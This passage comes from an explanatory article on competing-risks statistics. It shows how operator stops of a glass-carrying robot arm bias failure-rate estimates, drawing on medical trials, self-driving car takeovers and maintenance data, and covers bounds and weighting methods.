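| Stops 18, 16 and 4 trials, as in the log | 12.0% |
| Stops 50 trials after carrying | 11.2% |
| Stops 50 trials after pick-up | 9.0% |

Early stops reduce the breakage figure most because they keep the arm from reaching the stage where it breaks the most glasses. A nervous operator would therefore make the packing arm look safer by this figure, but would also lower its mean time between interventions, which makes it look worse.

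A fall in one risk can also hide progress against another. According to *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer*, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was essentially the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically. Some people saved by better heart care may have lived long enough to die of cancer, which would hide progress against cancer. Similarly, if a software update makes a robot arm move more smoothly, its operator may let more trials reach the last stage, and the number of broken glasses could rise even though the arm has improved.

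The table holds the failure hazards fixed, but a real operator would probably change them. If the operator is good at spotting trials that are about to go wrong, the failure hazard among the trials left running is lower than it would be without any stops. Wang and Du point out that analysts can estimate a cause-specific hazard correctly however stops and failures are related, because its definition involves only observed events. The 5% hazard during carrying is therefore a sound estimate for trials that this operator allowed to get that far, but the arm's hazard may be different with nobody watching.

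### Fine-Gray regression

Testers often want to know how a condition such as speed or lighting affects failures. A common method for competing risks is Fine-Gray regression, published in 1999, which models the cumulative incidence directly. It uses a modified hazard, the subdistribution hazard, whose at-risk group includes every trial that hasn't failed, even those that the operator has already stopped. In *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (2020), Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen write it as:

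λ(t) = r(t) × h_fail(t)

Here r(t) is the share of the enlarged at-risk group that is still running. A stopped trial can't fail, so keeping it in the group lowers the hazard. The regression therefore matches what happens under supervision, but its coefficients can mislead anyone who reads them as facts about the robot.

For example, suppose the testers run 100 trials at each of two speeds, with no breakages during pick-up:

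- At the slow speed, the operator stops 10 trials after pick-up. The arm breaks 9 glasses in the other 90, so h is 10%, r is 0.9 and λ is 9%.
- At the fast speed, the operator stops 50 trials after pick-up. The arm breaks 8 glasses in the other 50, so h is 16%, r is 0.5 and λ is 8%.

The arm is 60% more likely to break a glass at the fast speed if the trial continues. But the operator protected the glasses by stopping half of the fast trials, so the ratio of the subdistribution hazards is 8/9, or 0.89. That ratio makes it look as if speed protected the glasses.

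Reversals like this occur in real data. Buzkova's *Competing risk of mortality in association studies of non-fatal events* (2021) compares the two approaches in 5,265 people aged 65 and over. During 22 years of follow-up, 13% broke a hip and 76% died without breaking one. Diabetes was associated with a higher cause-specific hazard of fracture (ratio 1.19) but a lower Fine-Gray hazard (0.79), though neither ratio was clearly different from 1. Better kidney function was associated with a slightly lower cause-specific hazard (0.95, also compatible with no effect) but a significantly higher Fine-Gray hazard (1.09), presumably because people with healthy kidneys lived long enough to break a hip.

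Buzkova shows why by counting years at risk. The participants spent 59,776 person-years alive without a fracture, but the Fine-Gray approach counts 107,238 because it keeps people who die without a fracture "at risk" until the end of the study. For a robot, this would be like counting the time an arm stands still after a stop as running time. Buzkova also cites a review of medical papers from 2015 that found that 91% of those using the method interpreted its results unclearly or incorrectly.

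Cause-specific regression avoids this problem, but it doesn't isolate the robot's own tendency to fail either if stops and failures are related. Wang and Du simulated a drug that cut the underlying hazard of heart events by 20%, a hazard ratio of 0.80. When deaths from other causes were common and strongly correlated with heart events, the estimated ratio depended on how the drug affected those deaths. If it halved their hazard, the ratio was about 1.05, so the drug looked useless. If it raised their hazard by half, the ratio was about 0.47.

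These problems almost vanished when competing deaths occurred at around 1% a year, a typical rate in heart trials. In a real trial with 9,901 patients, the two regression methods gave ratios within 0.01 of each other. Robot testers can take little reassurance from these results, because their operators may stop 38% of trials.

### Why the log can't reveal whether stops are independent

Since so much depends on whether stops and failures are independent, it would be useful to test this. A log with exact times might make that possible. If stops prevent failures, they might cluster when failures are common.

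Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no such test can work. The proof concerns laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death, but it also applies to an arm that runs until it fails or someone stops it. Each run has a time t at which the arm would fail if nobody stopped it, and a time u at which the operator would stop it if it hadn't failed. The log records only the earlier time and which of the two it was.

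Let H(t, u) be the probability that the failure would come after t and the stop after u. Tsiatis's first theorem is that the rate of recorded failures at any moment depends only on how H changes with t where t = u. The robot-alone failure curve is 1 − H(t, 0), so it depends on values of H at u = 0, which the log doesn't contain.

The second theorem is that for any pattern of recorded failures and stops, some pair of independent failure and stop times would produce the same pattern. One can construct this pair by giving each time the observed hazard of its ending and assuming that the two times are independent. A model with independent stops can therefore always fit the data perfectly. Tsiatis notes that researchers often expressed satisfaction when such a model fitted well, although the fit was no evidence for independence.

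Tsiatis illustrates this with the joint distribution:

H(t, u) = exp(−at − bu − ctu)

Suppose that a is 0.1 per hour, b is 0.2 per hour and c is 0.02 per hour squared. If nobody stops the arm, u is zero and the chance that it runs past time t is e^(−0.1t). The probability that it fails within 5 hours is therefore 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39.3%.

With the operator present, the failure hazard among runs still going is a + ct, which rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.2 after 5 hours. The Kaplan-Meier estimate accumulates this observed hazard, so as the number of runs grows, the estimated failure probability approaches 1 − exp(−at − ct²/2), which at 5 hours is 1 − e^(−0.75) = 52.8%.

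The estimate is too high because the operator in this example tends to stop the runs that would have lasted longest. Runs stopped right at the start would have lasted 20 hours on average, compared with 10 hours for all runs.

But 52.8% would be the correct answer for a different arm, whose failure hazard really is 0.1 + 0.02t and whose operator stops it independently at a rate of 0.2 + 0.02t. The two arms would produce the same log:

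| By 5 hours | Arm with dependent stops | Arm with independent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Stops | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Still running | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Would have failed without any stops | 39.3% | 52.8% |

The logs match at every other time too, so a million runs of each arm wouldn't show which was which.

Running the arm alone on other occasions would show its failure curve, but the testers might still not know how soon after each stop the failure would have come. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) describes Crowder's 1991 result that, even if the distributions of stop times and failure times are both known, the log doesn't determine how the two times are related.

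### Peterson's bounds on the failure curve

In 1976, Peterson published bounds that hold however stops and failures are related. They extend the worst-case bounds for the final failure rate to every moment of the trial. By any time t, at least the recorded failures would have happened without the stops. At most, every run that had ended by then, in a failure or a stop, would have failed:

recorded failures by t ≤ failures by t without stops ≤ recorded failures and stops by t

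In Tsiatis's example, the bounds at 5 hours are 31.5% and 86.5%. Both 39.3% and 52.8% lie between them, as they must.

In *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, Bedford and Meilijson (1997) found a tighter upper bound for cases where many stops happen at exactly the same time. A trial that was still intact when the operator stopped it at time t can't have failed by time t. In the glass trials, every stop comes at the end of a stage, after that stage's failures, so the stops in a stage don't count towards the upper bound until the next stage.

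| By the end of | Lower bound | Upper bound with stops exactly at stage ends | Peterson's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Carry | 6% | 24% | 40% |
| Set down | 12% | 46% | 50% |

The 46% upper bound assumes that the stop times are exact. If the operator made the last 4 stops slightly before the glass stood safely on the tray, the glass could still have broken in those trials, and the upper bound is 50% as before.

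Some curves between the bounds are impossible. Bedford and Meilijson show that the gap between the true curve and the lower bound can never shrink, because each recorded failure would also have happened without the operator. If 24% of trials would have failed by the end of carrying, the final failure rate would have to be at least 30%, because the arm broke 6 more glasses while setting them down.

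This rule makes extra assumptions more useful. Suppose the tester in Tsiatis's example assumes that the arm's failure hazard without stops is constant. Recorded failures start at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and failures and stops together start at 0.3 per hour, so the constant hazard must lie between those two rates. The probability of failure by 5 hours must then lie between 39.3% and 77.7%, instead of between 31.5% and 86.5%. The range is still wide, and the tester can't confirm from the log that the hazard is constant.

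### What covariates can add

Tsiatis's theorem concerns logs that record only when and how each trial ended. Heckman and Honoré proved in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that, under certain assumptions, one can recover both separate distributions and the relation between them if the log also records covariates, meaning the conditions of each trial.

Part of their argument resembles the test with a plastic cup. If some condition makes the operator almost never stop the arm, nearly every failure under that condition goes into the log. The failure curve is then visible, and a model can carry it over to the trials with glass. This requires three strong assumptions:

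- Each covariate multiplies the underlying cumulative hazard by the same factor at all times.
- The covariates can push the failure and stop hazards up and down separately, from almost zero to extremely high.
- The remaining dependence between stops and failures is the same under all conditions.

An operator who relaxes when the arm carries plastic might also react to different warning signs, which would violate the last of these.

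Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, use covariates that affect only one kind of ending. For the arm, the distance from the operator's hand to the button might affect only stops, and hidden wear in the gripper pads might affect only failures. The analyst must also assume a mathematical family for the dependence between stops and failures, but can then estimate its strength. Hiabu and colleagues used 100,000 observations in each simulated data set, and warn that smaller samples give very noisy or biased estimates. At one minute per trial, 100,000 trials would take about ten weeks of testing around the clock.

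Testers who don't assume a family for the dependence can learn much less. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) shows that if two covariates affect failures but not stops, testers can learn the ratio of their effects from the data. A tester might learn that a millimetre of pad wear affects failures three times as much as ten extra grams of glass, but not how often the arm would fail.

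Even that ratio depends on finding conditions that make the arm fail more often without making the operator stop it more often. Pad wear doesn't meet this requirement if worn pads let the glass slip visibly before it falls, because the operator will then press the button sooner.

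## Working out which way the bias runs

Testers can't tell from a log whether an operator mostly stops trials that would have failed or ones that would have succeeded, so they need other evidence. Suppose two operators supervise 100 trials each with the glass, on different arms, and both logs show 12 broken glasses, 38 stops and 50 deliveries.

| | Discerning operator | Nervous operator |
|---|---|---|
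| Trials that would have failed without stops | 30 | 14 |
| Stops among those trials | 18 | 2 |
| Trials that would have succeeded without stops | 70 | 86 |
| Stops among those trials | 20 | 36 |
| Would-have-failed share, q | 47% | 5% |
| Robot-alone failure rate | 30% | 14% |

The nervous operator's arm is less than half as likely to fail as the other arm, but every method gives both the same result. The next table shows the errors in percentage points.

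| Treatment of stops | Estimated failure rate | Error with the discerning operator | Error with the nervous operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12% | −18 | −2 |
| Censored (Kaplan-Meier) | 16.2% | −13.8 | +2.2 |
| Dropped | 19.4% | −10.6 | +5.4 |
| Failures | 50% | +20 | +36 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the failure rate is right if about 4 of the 38 stopped trials would have failed, and dropping the stopped trials gives the right rate if about 7 would have. A tester can therefore work out the direction of the error without knowing exactly how many would have failed. The Kaplan-Meier estimate can be at most 4.2 points too high, because the arm broke 12 glasses, but it can be up to 33.8 points too low. Without any information about the operator, underestimating the failure rate is the bigger worry.

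The nervous operator's choices are only slightly worse than pressing the button at random, though they look absurd. This operator stops 14% of the trials that were going to fail and 42% of the good ones. An operator who pressed at random, as the Kaplan-Meier method assumes, would stop 26% of the failing trials and 40% of the good ones. The share is lower for failing trials because some glasses break before the operator presses the button.

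If a is the share of failing trials that the operator stops in time, the observed failures are the remaining 1 − a, so:

robot-alone failure rate = f/(1 − a)

The discerning operator stops 18 of 30 failing trials, so a is 60% and the rate is 12%/0.4 = 30%. For the nervous operator, a is 2/14 and the rate is 14%. The log contains neither a nor q, but a describes the operator, and testers can measure it in separate trials.

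### Interventions that outnumber the harms they prevent

Ankile and colleagues suspected that their operators corrected some episodes that would have succeeded, but they couldn't tell from their counts how many. Measuring this requires comparable cases in which nobody intervenes. Cardiologists have made such a comparison for implanted defibrillators, which monitor a patient's heartbeat and give an electric shock when they detect a dangerously fast rhythm. After a shock, nobody knows whether the heart would have stopped without it.

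According to *Are implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks a surrogate for sudden cardiac death* (2006), earlier trials treated the number of shocks as equal to the number of extra deaths among patients without the device. The equivalent in robot testing would be counting every human intervention as a failure. The paper checked this practice against DEFINITE, a trial of 458 patients whose weakened heart muscle was not due to blocked arteries. Half were randomly assigned to standard drugs and half to the same drugs plus a defibrillator.

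There were 15 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among the 229 patients without the device and 3 among the 229 with it. But 33 of the patients with the device received a total of 70 appropriate shocks, meaning shocks in response to a genuine dangerous rhythm. Patients with the device had about twice the hazard of an "arrhythmic event", meaning a shock or a sudden death (hazard ratio 2.12, 95% interval 1.15 to 3.89).

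Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of dangerous rhythms. The most likely explanation is that many of the rhythms that triggered shocks would have ended on their own, which is also the paper's conclusion.

The two groups allow a rough estimate of q. Without their devices, about 15 patients in the second group would have died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest. Only 3 did, so the shocks prevented about 12 such events among the 33 shocked patients, and q is about 36%. Allowing only for chance variation in the count of 15, q could range from about 16% to 66%.

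Using 36% for the glass trials would be a mistake. The defibrillators followed a fixed rule, with a threshold of 180 beats per minute according to the American College of Cardiology's *Defibrillators in Nonischemic Cardiomyopathy Treatment Evaluation* (DEFINITE). An operator has no such threshold and may press the button before anything has gone wrong, which would make q lower. But q could also be higher, because a fast heart rhythm can settle down, while a glass already tipping over the table edge won't right itself. DEFINITE shows that q can be far below 1 even when every intervention responds to a real danger, but not what q is for a particular robot and operator.

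The result also depends on which harms count. When the researchers included fainting as a possible arrhythmic event in both groups, the hazard ratio fell to 1.20 (0.77 to 1.87), so the groups no longer clearly differed. Some shocks that didn't prevent a death may have prevented a faint. Similarly, a stop that wasn't needed to keep a glass from breaking may have saved it from a hard knock. Before calling a stop needless, testers should check whether their definition of failure includes the smaller harm.

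Defibrillators also give false alarms. Seegers, Hnatkova and colleagues (2017), in *T-wave loop area from a pre-implant 12-lead ECG*, followed 605 patients for an average of 3.8 years. Appropriate shocks occurred in 114 patients and inappropriate ones in 53, and 21 had both. Of the 146 patients who were shocked, 32 (22%) had only inappropriate shocks.

The number of shocks also depends on the device's settings. The devices in Seegers and colleagues' study waited before giving a shock and often tried to correct the rhythm with rapid pacing first, which kept the shock rate low. An operator who waits a second longer before pressing the button will likewise stop the same robot less often.

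Seegers and colleagues still use appropriate shocks as a stand-in for fatal rhythms, arguing that the count may be too high but is certainly not too low. The same argument supports using the stops plus the observed failures as an upper bound on the robot-alone failure rate. The total must include the observed failures because the operator doesn't prevent all harm, just as 3 patients in DEFINITE died or had a cardiac arrest despite having a defibrillator.

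### Judging takeovers one by one

Road tests of self-driving cars rarely have a comparison group without a safety driver, so researchers have to judge each takeover separately. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a Volkswagen van running a modified version of Autoware, an open-source driving program. The van drove itself for 236 km in 26 rides over four days. People took control 30 times, about once every 8 km.

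An expert went through the recordings afterwards and assigned each takeover to one of five levels.

| Level | What would probably have happened without the takeover | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident | 13, including precautionary |
| Precautionary | The van was misbehaving but would have recovered | Included above |
| Regulatory violation | A broken traffic rule, with no immediate danger | 3 |
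| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely and would have stayed stuck | 8 |
| False positive | Nothing, because the van was driving safely and legally | 6 |

At most 13 of the 30 takeovers, or 43%, prevented a probable accident. If getting stuck or driving through a red light also counts as a failure, the share rises to at most 24 of 30, or 80%. The result is certain only for the takeovers in which the van got stuck. It had already failed to continue when somebody took over, so these takeovers belong with the observed failures.

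Five of the six false positives happened as the van approached an object it had detected, and the sixth at a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute these takeovers to a lack of trust. The drivers had some reason not to trust the van, because on eight other occasions it lost track of an object that was still there. In one case it lost track of a bus directly ahead and started to accelerate towards it. A driver who can't tell whether the van has detected an obstacle may sensibly brake every time, and most of those takeovers will turn out to be needless. Seegert and colleagues suggest showing the driver how confident the system is.

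The levels are still one expert's predictions of how the interrupted drives would have ended. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are subjective, and the expert did not have the drivers' own accounts. But besides video, the expert had the outputs the researchers recorded from Autoware's separate modules for detecting objects and planning a path. The expert could therefore check whether the van had detected the obstacle and what it was about to do.

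A robot arm controlled by a single neural network may not record anything comparable. If the network plans several movements at once, testers can at least save those the arm had not yet made when the operator stopped it. A planned turn back towards the tray would suggest that the stop was precautionary.

### Models of staff who act on warning signs

Maintenance crews affect failure data in the same way as robot operators. A crew may take a pump out of service because it has started to vibrate, and then nobody learns when it would have failed. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) calls it unreasonable to assume that such repairs are independent of failures, because the crew probably knows something about the state of the machine. Bedford and Cooke say in *Reliability databases in perspective* that the assumption is often unwarranted for reliability data.

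*The Design of Reliability Data-Bases .2. Competing Risk and Data-Compression* (Cooke, 1996) presents models in which maintenance intercepts developing failures. Let X be the time at which a machine fails or would have failed, and Z the time at which the crew steps in. Random signs censoring, a model from Cooke's work, assumes that the event Z < X is independent of X. In other words, the machine gives some sign before it fails, and the crew is equally likely to catch that sign whether the machine would have lasted an hour or a year.

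The failures the crew misses are then a random sample of all the failures that would have happened. Their times show how long the machine lasts without maintenance, so the analyst doesn't need the times of the repairs.

This changes the result for the packing arm, which ran for 1,620 minutes in 50 stretches. The 12 stretches that ended in a broken glass lasted 40 minutes on average, so under random signs the arm's mean time to failure without an operator is 40 minutes. Dividing the total running time by 12 had given 135 minutes.

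If the signs are random, counting the 1,140 minutes that the arm ran before stops is misleading. The 38 stopped stretches would also have lasted 40 minutes on average, but the operator ended them after an average of 30, so the stops came an average of 10 minutes before the arm would have failed.

With a constant hazard, the 95% interval for the 40-minute estimate is about 24 to 77 minutes. The interval for the 135-minute estimate was 77 to 261 minutes, so the two barely touch. The random signs assumption is also close to the most pessimistic one possible here, since the mean would be 32.4 minutes if every stop had come just before a failure.

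### Checking whether random signs fits the log

Random signs can't describe every log. In *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance* (2003), Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve give a condition that Cooke proved in 1993:

P(Z ≤ t | Z < X) > P(X ≤ t | X < Z) for every t > 0

The left side is the share of all stops that have happened by time t, and the right side is the same share for failures. A random signs model can reproduce the log exactly if and only if the first share is larger than the second at every time t.

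The means of 40 and 30 minutes are a good sign, because stops that always run ahead must also come earlier on average. But a full check needs the length of every stretch. Suppose the 50 stretches ended as follows:

| Time since the restart | Failures so far | Stops so far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| 30 minutes | 6 of 12 (50%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| 60 minutes | 9 of 12 (75%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
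| 120 minutes | 12 of 12 | 38 of 38 |

The stops are ahead at 15, 30 and 60 minutes, so the data pass at these times. But with only 12 failures, gaps of 12 or 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Passing the check doesn't show that random signs is true. Tsiatis proved that a model with independent stops can reproduce any log, so the same 50 stretches are compatible with a mean time to failure of 40 minutes and with one of 135 minutes. More stretches wouldn't help if each restart leaves the arm as good as new. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004) explain in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks* that even an endless series of such restarts doesn't reveal the underlying failure times without untestable assumptions.

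Real data can be just as ambiguous. Lindqvist and Langseth (2004), in *Statistical Modelling and Inference for Component Failure Times Under Preventive Maintenance*, analyse radios that an airline removed from its aircraft because they seemed faulty. Of 325 removed radios, 107 worked when the maintenance centre tested them. Removals of working radios tended to come earlier than confirmed failures, as the random signs model requires. But Lindqvist and colleagues couldn't reject the simplest alternative either, which is independent removals with constant hazards (p ≈ 0.15). Their fitted values imply that assuming independence would make the estimated mean time to failure about 1.4 times as long.

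### How soon before a failure the operator acts

Random signs leaves open when the crew acts on a sign. Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve's repair alert model adds a rule for this. If a machine would have failed at time x and the crew steps in first, the probability that it has done so by time z is:

P(Z ≤ z | Z < X, X = x) = G(z)/G(x)

G is an increasing function that starts at zero and rises fastest when the crew is most alert. A simple choice is G(t) = t^β. If β is 1, the crew is equally likely to act at any moment before the failure. With a larger β, the crew tends to act closer to the failure. The average time of a stop is β/(β + 1) times the mean time to failure.

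For the packing arm, 30 minutes is three quarters of 40 minutes, so β is 3. On this model, seven out of eight stops come in the second half of the time the arm would have run before failing. An operator like this uses the warning signs well but still stops the arm some time before it would fail.

The estimate of β is very uncertain, though. From 100 simulated observations with a true β of 3, Lindqvist and colleagues estimated 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to infinity. Fitting the repair alert model also can't support the random signs assumption, because the model fits any log that meets Cooke's condition.

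### When random signs goes wrong

The random signs assumption fits an operator who stops the arm only when there are real signs of trouble. A nervous operator also stops it when there are none, and has more chances to do so in a stretch that would have lasted two hours than in one that would have lasted ten minutes. The stretches that end in failure are then mostly short ones. Averaging them makes the arm look less reliable than it is, so the 40-minute average would be too low.

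Fatigue can cause the opposite error. If the operator notices most warning signs soon after a restart but misses them an hour later, late failures are more likely to get into the log than early ones, so the average time to failure among logged failures is too long.

When trials can succeed, the model gives the share of failures at each stage but not the total number of failures. In the 100 glass trials, suppose that the operator is equally likely to stop a failing trial whichever stage it would have failed in. The observed failures then have the right proportions: one sixth during pick-up, one third during carrying and half during setting down. But the number of trials that would have failed is still unknown, because it depends on a, the share of failing trials that the operator stopped. If the assumption is extended to successful trials, so that the operator is equally likely to stop a good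 trial and a bad one, the result is 19.4%, the same as dropping the stops.

### Signs of a high or low q

Testers can still look for clues about the operator in a detailed log.

| What to compare | Suggests a high q | Suggests a low q |
|---|---|---|
| State of the arm when the operator pressed the button | Glass slipping, or close to the edge and moving towards it | Glass secure, or arm already turning back |
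| Broken glasses | The operator often pressed the button too late | The operator hardly ever reacted before the glass broke |
| Conditions with many stops | Worn gripper pads, which also cause more breakages | Expensive glasses, which break no more often than cheap ones |
| Operators given similar trials | Those who stop more see fewer breakages | Those who stop more see just as many breakages |
| Reasons in the log | Specific, such as "slipping out of the grip" | Vague, such as "looked odd" |

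Late stops are useful because the result is known. If the operator pressed the button too late in 9 of the 12 trials with broken glasses, the breakages gave visible warning and the operator was responding to it, so the other stops are more likely to have been responses to real danger too. If the operator didn't react in any of the 12, the failures probably came without visible warning, and it is doubtful that many of the 38 stopped trials were about to fail.

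The timing of stops is harder to interpret. In the invented data, the operator made 18 stops in the stage after pick-up, when the arm broke only 2 glasses. The operator may have been nervous early on, or may have caught nearly every trial that was going badly. Counts by stage can't distinguish between these explanations, but the position of the glass at each stop might.

Comparing operators gives a numerical estimate of how often the extra stops prevented a failure. In the earlier example with two operators and 50 trials each, operator A made 28 stops and saw 4 broken glasses, while operator B made 10 stops and saw 8. If random assignment gave both the same number of trials that would have failed without a stop, operator A must have stopped 4 more of them than operator B did. Operator A made 18 more stops, so about 22% of the extra stops prevented a breakage. DEFINITE allows the same comparison,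 with the group without defibrillators corresponding to an operator who never presses the button.

Operator B's 10 stops were presumably the more obvious cases, so q for all 38 stops is probably above 22%. That would make the Kaplan-Meier estimate too low, since it is right only if q is 11%. But a difference of 4 broken glasses could easily be chance, so the testers would need several times as many trials to rely on that difference.

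Testers can also measure a directly. They replace the glass with a plastic cup and disconnect the normal stop button, so pressing it only records the time. A second person keeps a working emergency stop in case the arm endangers somebody. Suppose the arm drops the cup in 10 of 40 trials, and the operator pressed the button before the drop in 6 of those 10. Then a is 60%, and the estimated robot-alone failure rate for the original 100 trials is 12%/0.4, or 30%.

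With only 10 dropped cups, the 95% interval for a is 31% to 83%. The corresponding failure rates range from 17% to more than 50%. The log already limits the rate to at most 50%, so such a small test mainly raises the lower end of the range. The test also assumes that the operator watches a plastic cup as anxiously as a glass. An operator who knows that the button does nothing may wait to see what happens, and the test would then underestimate a for the original trials.

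## Estimating what stopped trials would have done

Testing an operator with a plastic cup and a disconnected button shows how many failures that person tends to catch, but not how the 38 stopped trials already in the log would have ended. The easiest way to estimate that is to look at similar trials that the operator let run.

Suppose half of the 100 glass trials took place on a cluttered table and half on a clear one.

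| Table | Trials | Stops | Broken glasses | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Clear | 50 | 8 | 2 | 40 |

In the trials that nobody stopped, the arm broke a glass in 10 of 20 on the cluttered table and 2 of 42 on the clear one. Half of all trials took place on the cluttered table, but only 20 of the 62 unstopped trials did. Dropping the stopped trials therefore gives a failure rate of 19.4%, which comes from an easier set of trials than the arm faced overall.

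### Weighting the trials that ran on

Inverse probability weighting corrects this imbalance by letting some trials count more than once. Each trial that ran on gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that a trial of its kind runs on. On the cluttered table 20 of 50 trials did, so each counts as 50/20 = 2.5 trials. On the clear table each counts as 50/42 = 1.19. The stopped trials count as zero, because the others now stand in for them:

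robot-alone failure rate = (10 × 2.5 + 2 × 1.19)/100 = 27.4%

The standard error is about 5.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 39%.

*Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials* describes this kind of weighting as implicitly filling in the missing outcomes. Here it fills in 15 failures among the 30 stopped trials on the cluttered table and 0.4 among the 8 on the clear one, so q is about 40%. The analyst still has to assume that stopped trials would have failed as often as completed ones, but only among trials on the same kind of table.

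Medical researchers use the method for patients who leave a study early. Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014), in *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, used it to predict from an American health insurer's records whether patients would have a heart attack or stroke within five years. For 71% of the patients, the records were too short to show whether this had happened. Most of these patients had changed employers or were still enrolled when the study ended, so the researchers assumed that leaving had nothing to do with health and based the weights only on time.

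They also criticise a shortcut that enters each such patient twice, once with the event and once without, and splits the patient's weight between the two entries according to the average chance of a later event. Using this shortcut on the glass trials, with the average chances at each stage, would give the Kaplan-Meier figure of 16.2%. The shortcut ignores what is known about each case, such as how cluttered the table was.

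### Weights that change during a trial

The operator can see the clutter before a trial begins, but usually presses the button because of something that happens during the trial. Similarly, doctors decide when to start treatment partly from blood values they measure over time. *Prediction meets causal inference* explains how to estimate what would have happened to these patients without treatment. The analyst treats the start of treatment as censoring, then weights each patient who is still untreated by the inverse of their probability of being untreated at that point, given their measurements so far.

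*Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* builds these weights up one visit at a time. For a robot, the visits become stages or seconds:

W = ∏ 1/(1 − pₖ), multiplied over all stages k up to the present one

Here pₖ is the chance of a stop in stage k for a trial with the same history. Analysts usually estimate it with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no event from several measurements.

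For example, suppose the operator stops 30% of trials with an off-centre grip after pick-up and 50% of the rest after carrying. An off-centre trial that reaches the last stage has a weight of 1/(0.7 × 0.5) = 2.9, so a glass that breaks from an off-centre grip while the arm is setting it down counts as 2.9 failures. If the operator stops only 10% of trials with a firm grip at each of these points, a firm-grip trial that reaches the last stage has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.9) = 1.2.

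If every trial had the same chance of being stopped at each stage, these weights would be the Kaplan-Meier weights. The method therefore reduces to the Kaplan-Meier estimate when the analyst knows nothing about the individual trials.

### When weighting fails

Weighting requires some trials of every kind to continue without being stopped, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* defines the condition for treatments as every patient, whatever their history, having some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

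If the operator had stopped 49 of the 50 trials on the cluttered table, the remaining trial would count as 50. The estimated failure rate would then be 52.4% if the arm broke the glass in that trial and 2.4% if it didn't. *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship* (Ausset, Clémençon and Portier, 2019) avoids such cases by leaving out any region where the chance of escaping censoring is close to zero. Doing the same for the arm would mean reporting only the 4.8% failure rate from the clear table, which doesn't help a buyer whose tables are cluttered.

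The log must also contain whatever made the operator press the button. Suppose the operator noticed that condensation had made some of the glasses slippery, but the log has no field for it. The true failure rate is about 42% if all 30 stopped trials on the cluttered table involved wet glasses that would have fallen, and about 12% if none would have fallen. The weighted estimate is 27.4% in both cases. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* similarly warns that weighting may not remove the bias if it leaves out an important factor.

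Some of what operators react to is easy to record. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning. The robot made less progress just before they took over than at other times, so they seem to have stepped in when it stalled. A log of the remaining distance would capture the lack of progress.

But a more detailed log can make positivity harder to satisfy. If an operator always presses the button when the glass comes within 5 cm of the edge, and the log records that distance, there are no comparable trials that were allowed to continue. Weighting works best when the log records what operators respond to but they don't always respond the same way. Having several operators therefore helps, if some wait longer than others.

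In numerical experiments, Ausset and colleagues found that even moderately accurate weights gave much better predictions of durations than ignoring the censoring did. But their analysis assumes that the recorded information accounts for any link between censoring and the event, so it doesn't show that weighting would work for the wet glasses.

### Rerunning a random sample of the stops

Testers don't have to rely on similar trials if they can put the arm back where it was and let it continue. Suppose they pick 20 of the 38 stops at random, replace the glass with a plastic cup, keep everyone out of reach and let each trial finish. The arm drops the cup in 6 of them, so q is 30%:

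robot-alone failure rate = 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.38 = 23.4%

The Wilson interval for 6 out of 20 runs from 14.5% to 51.9%, which puts the failure rate between 17.5% and 31.7%. This range reflects only the uncertainty in q and treats the 12 broken glasses and 38 stops as fixed. Its lower end is slightly below the 18 failures the testers have already seen because the interval describes the stops this operator would make in general, not just these 38.

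Even 20 reruns can help choose between the earlier methods. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is right only if q is about 11%, and in that case 6 or more failures in 20 reruns would happen about 2% of the time. The 40% from weighting by clutter and the 19.4% from dropping the stops are both still plausible.

A clinic network in western Kenya used the same idea to find out what had happened to HIV patients who stopped coming. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) reports that 3,624 of 8,977 patients had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of them and, in 621 cases, found out whether the patient was alive.

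| Method | Estimated deaths within a year of enrolment |
|---|---|
| Deaths the clinics already knew about | 1.7% |
| Adding the deaths the outreach workers found | 2.8% |
| Weighting those deaths to represent all dropouts | 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method |

Adding the newly found deaths without weighting them hardly helped, because each of the 621 patients had to represent about six dropouts. The same mistake with the glass trials would be to add the 6 dropped cups to the 12 broken glasses and report 18%. Each rerun represents 38/20 = 1.9 stopped trials, so the 6 dropped cups count as 11.4 failures. Adding these to the 12 broken glasses again gives 23.4%. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* describes the same weight, 1 divided by the share of lost patients that the researchers traced.

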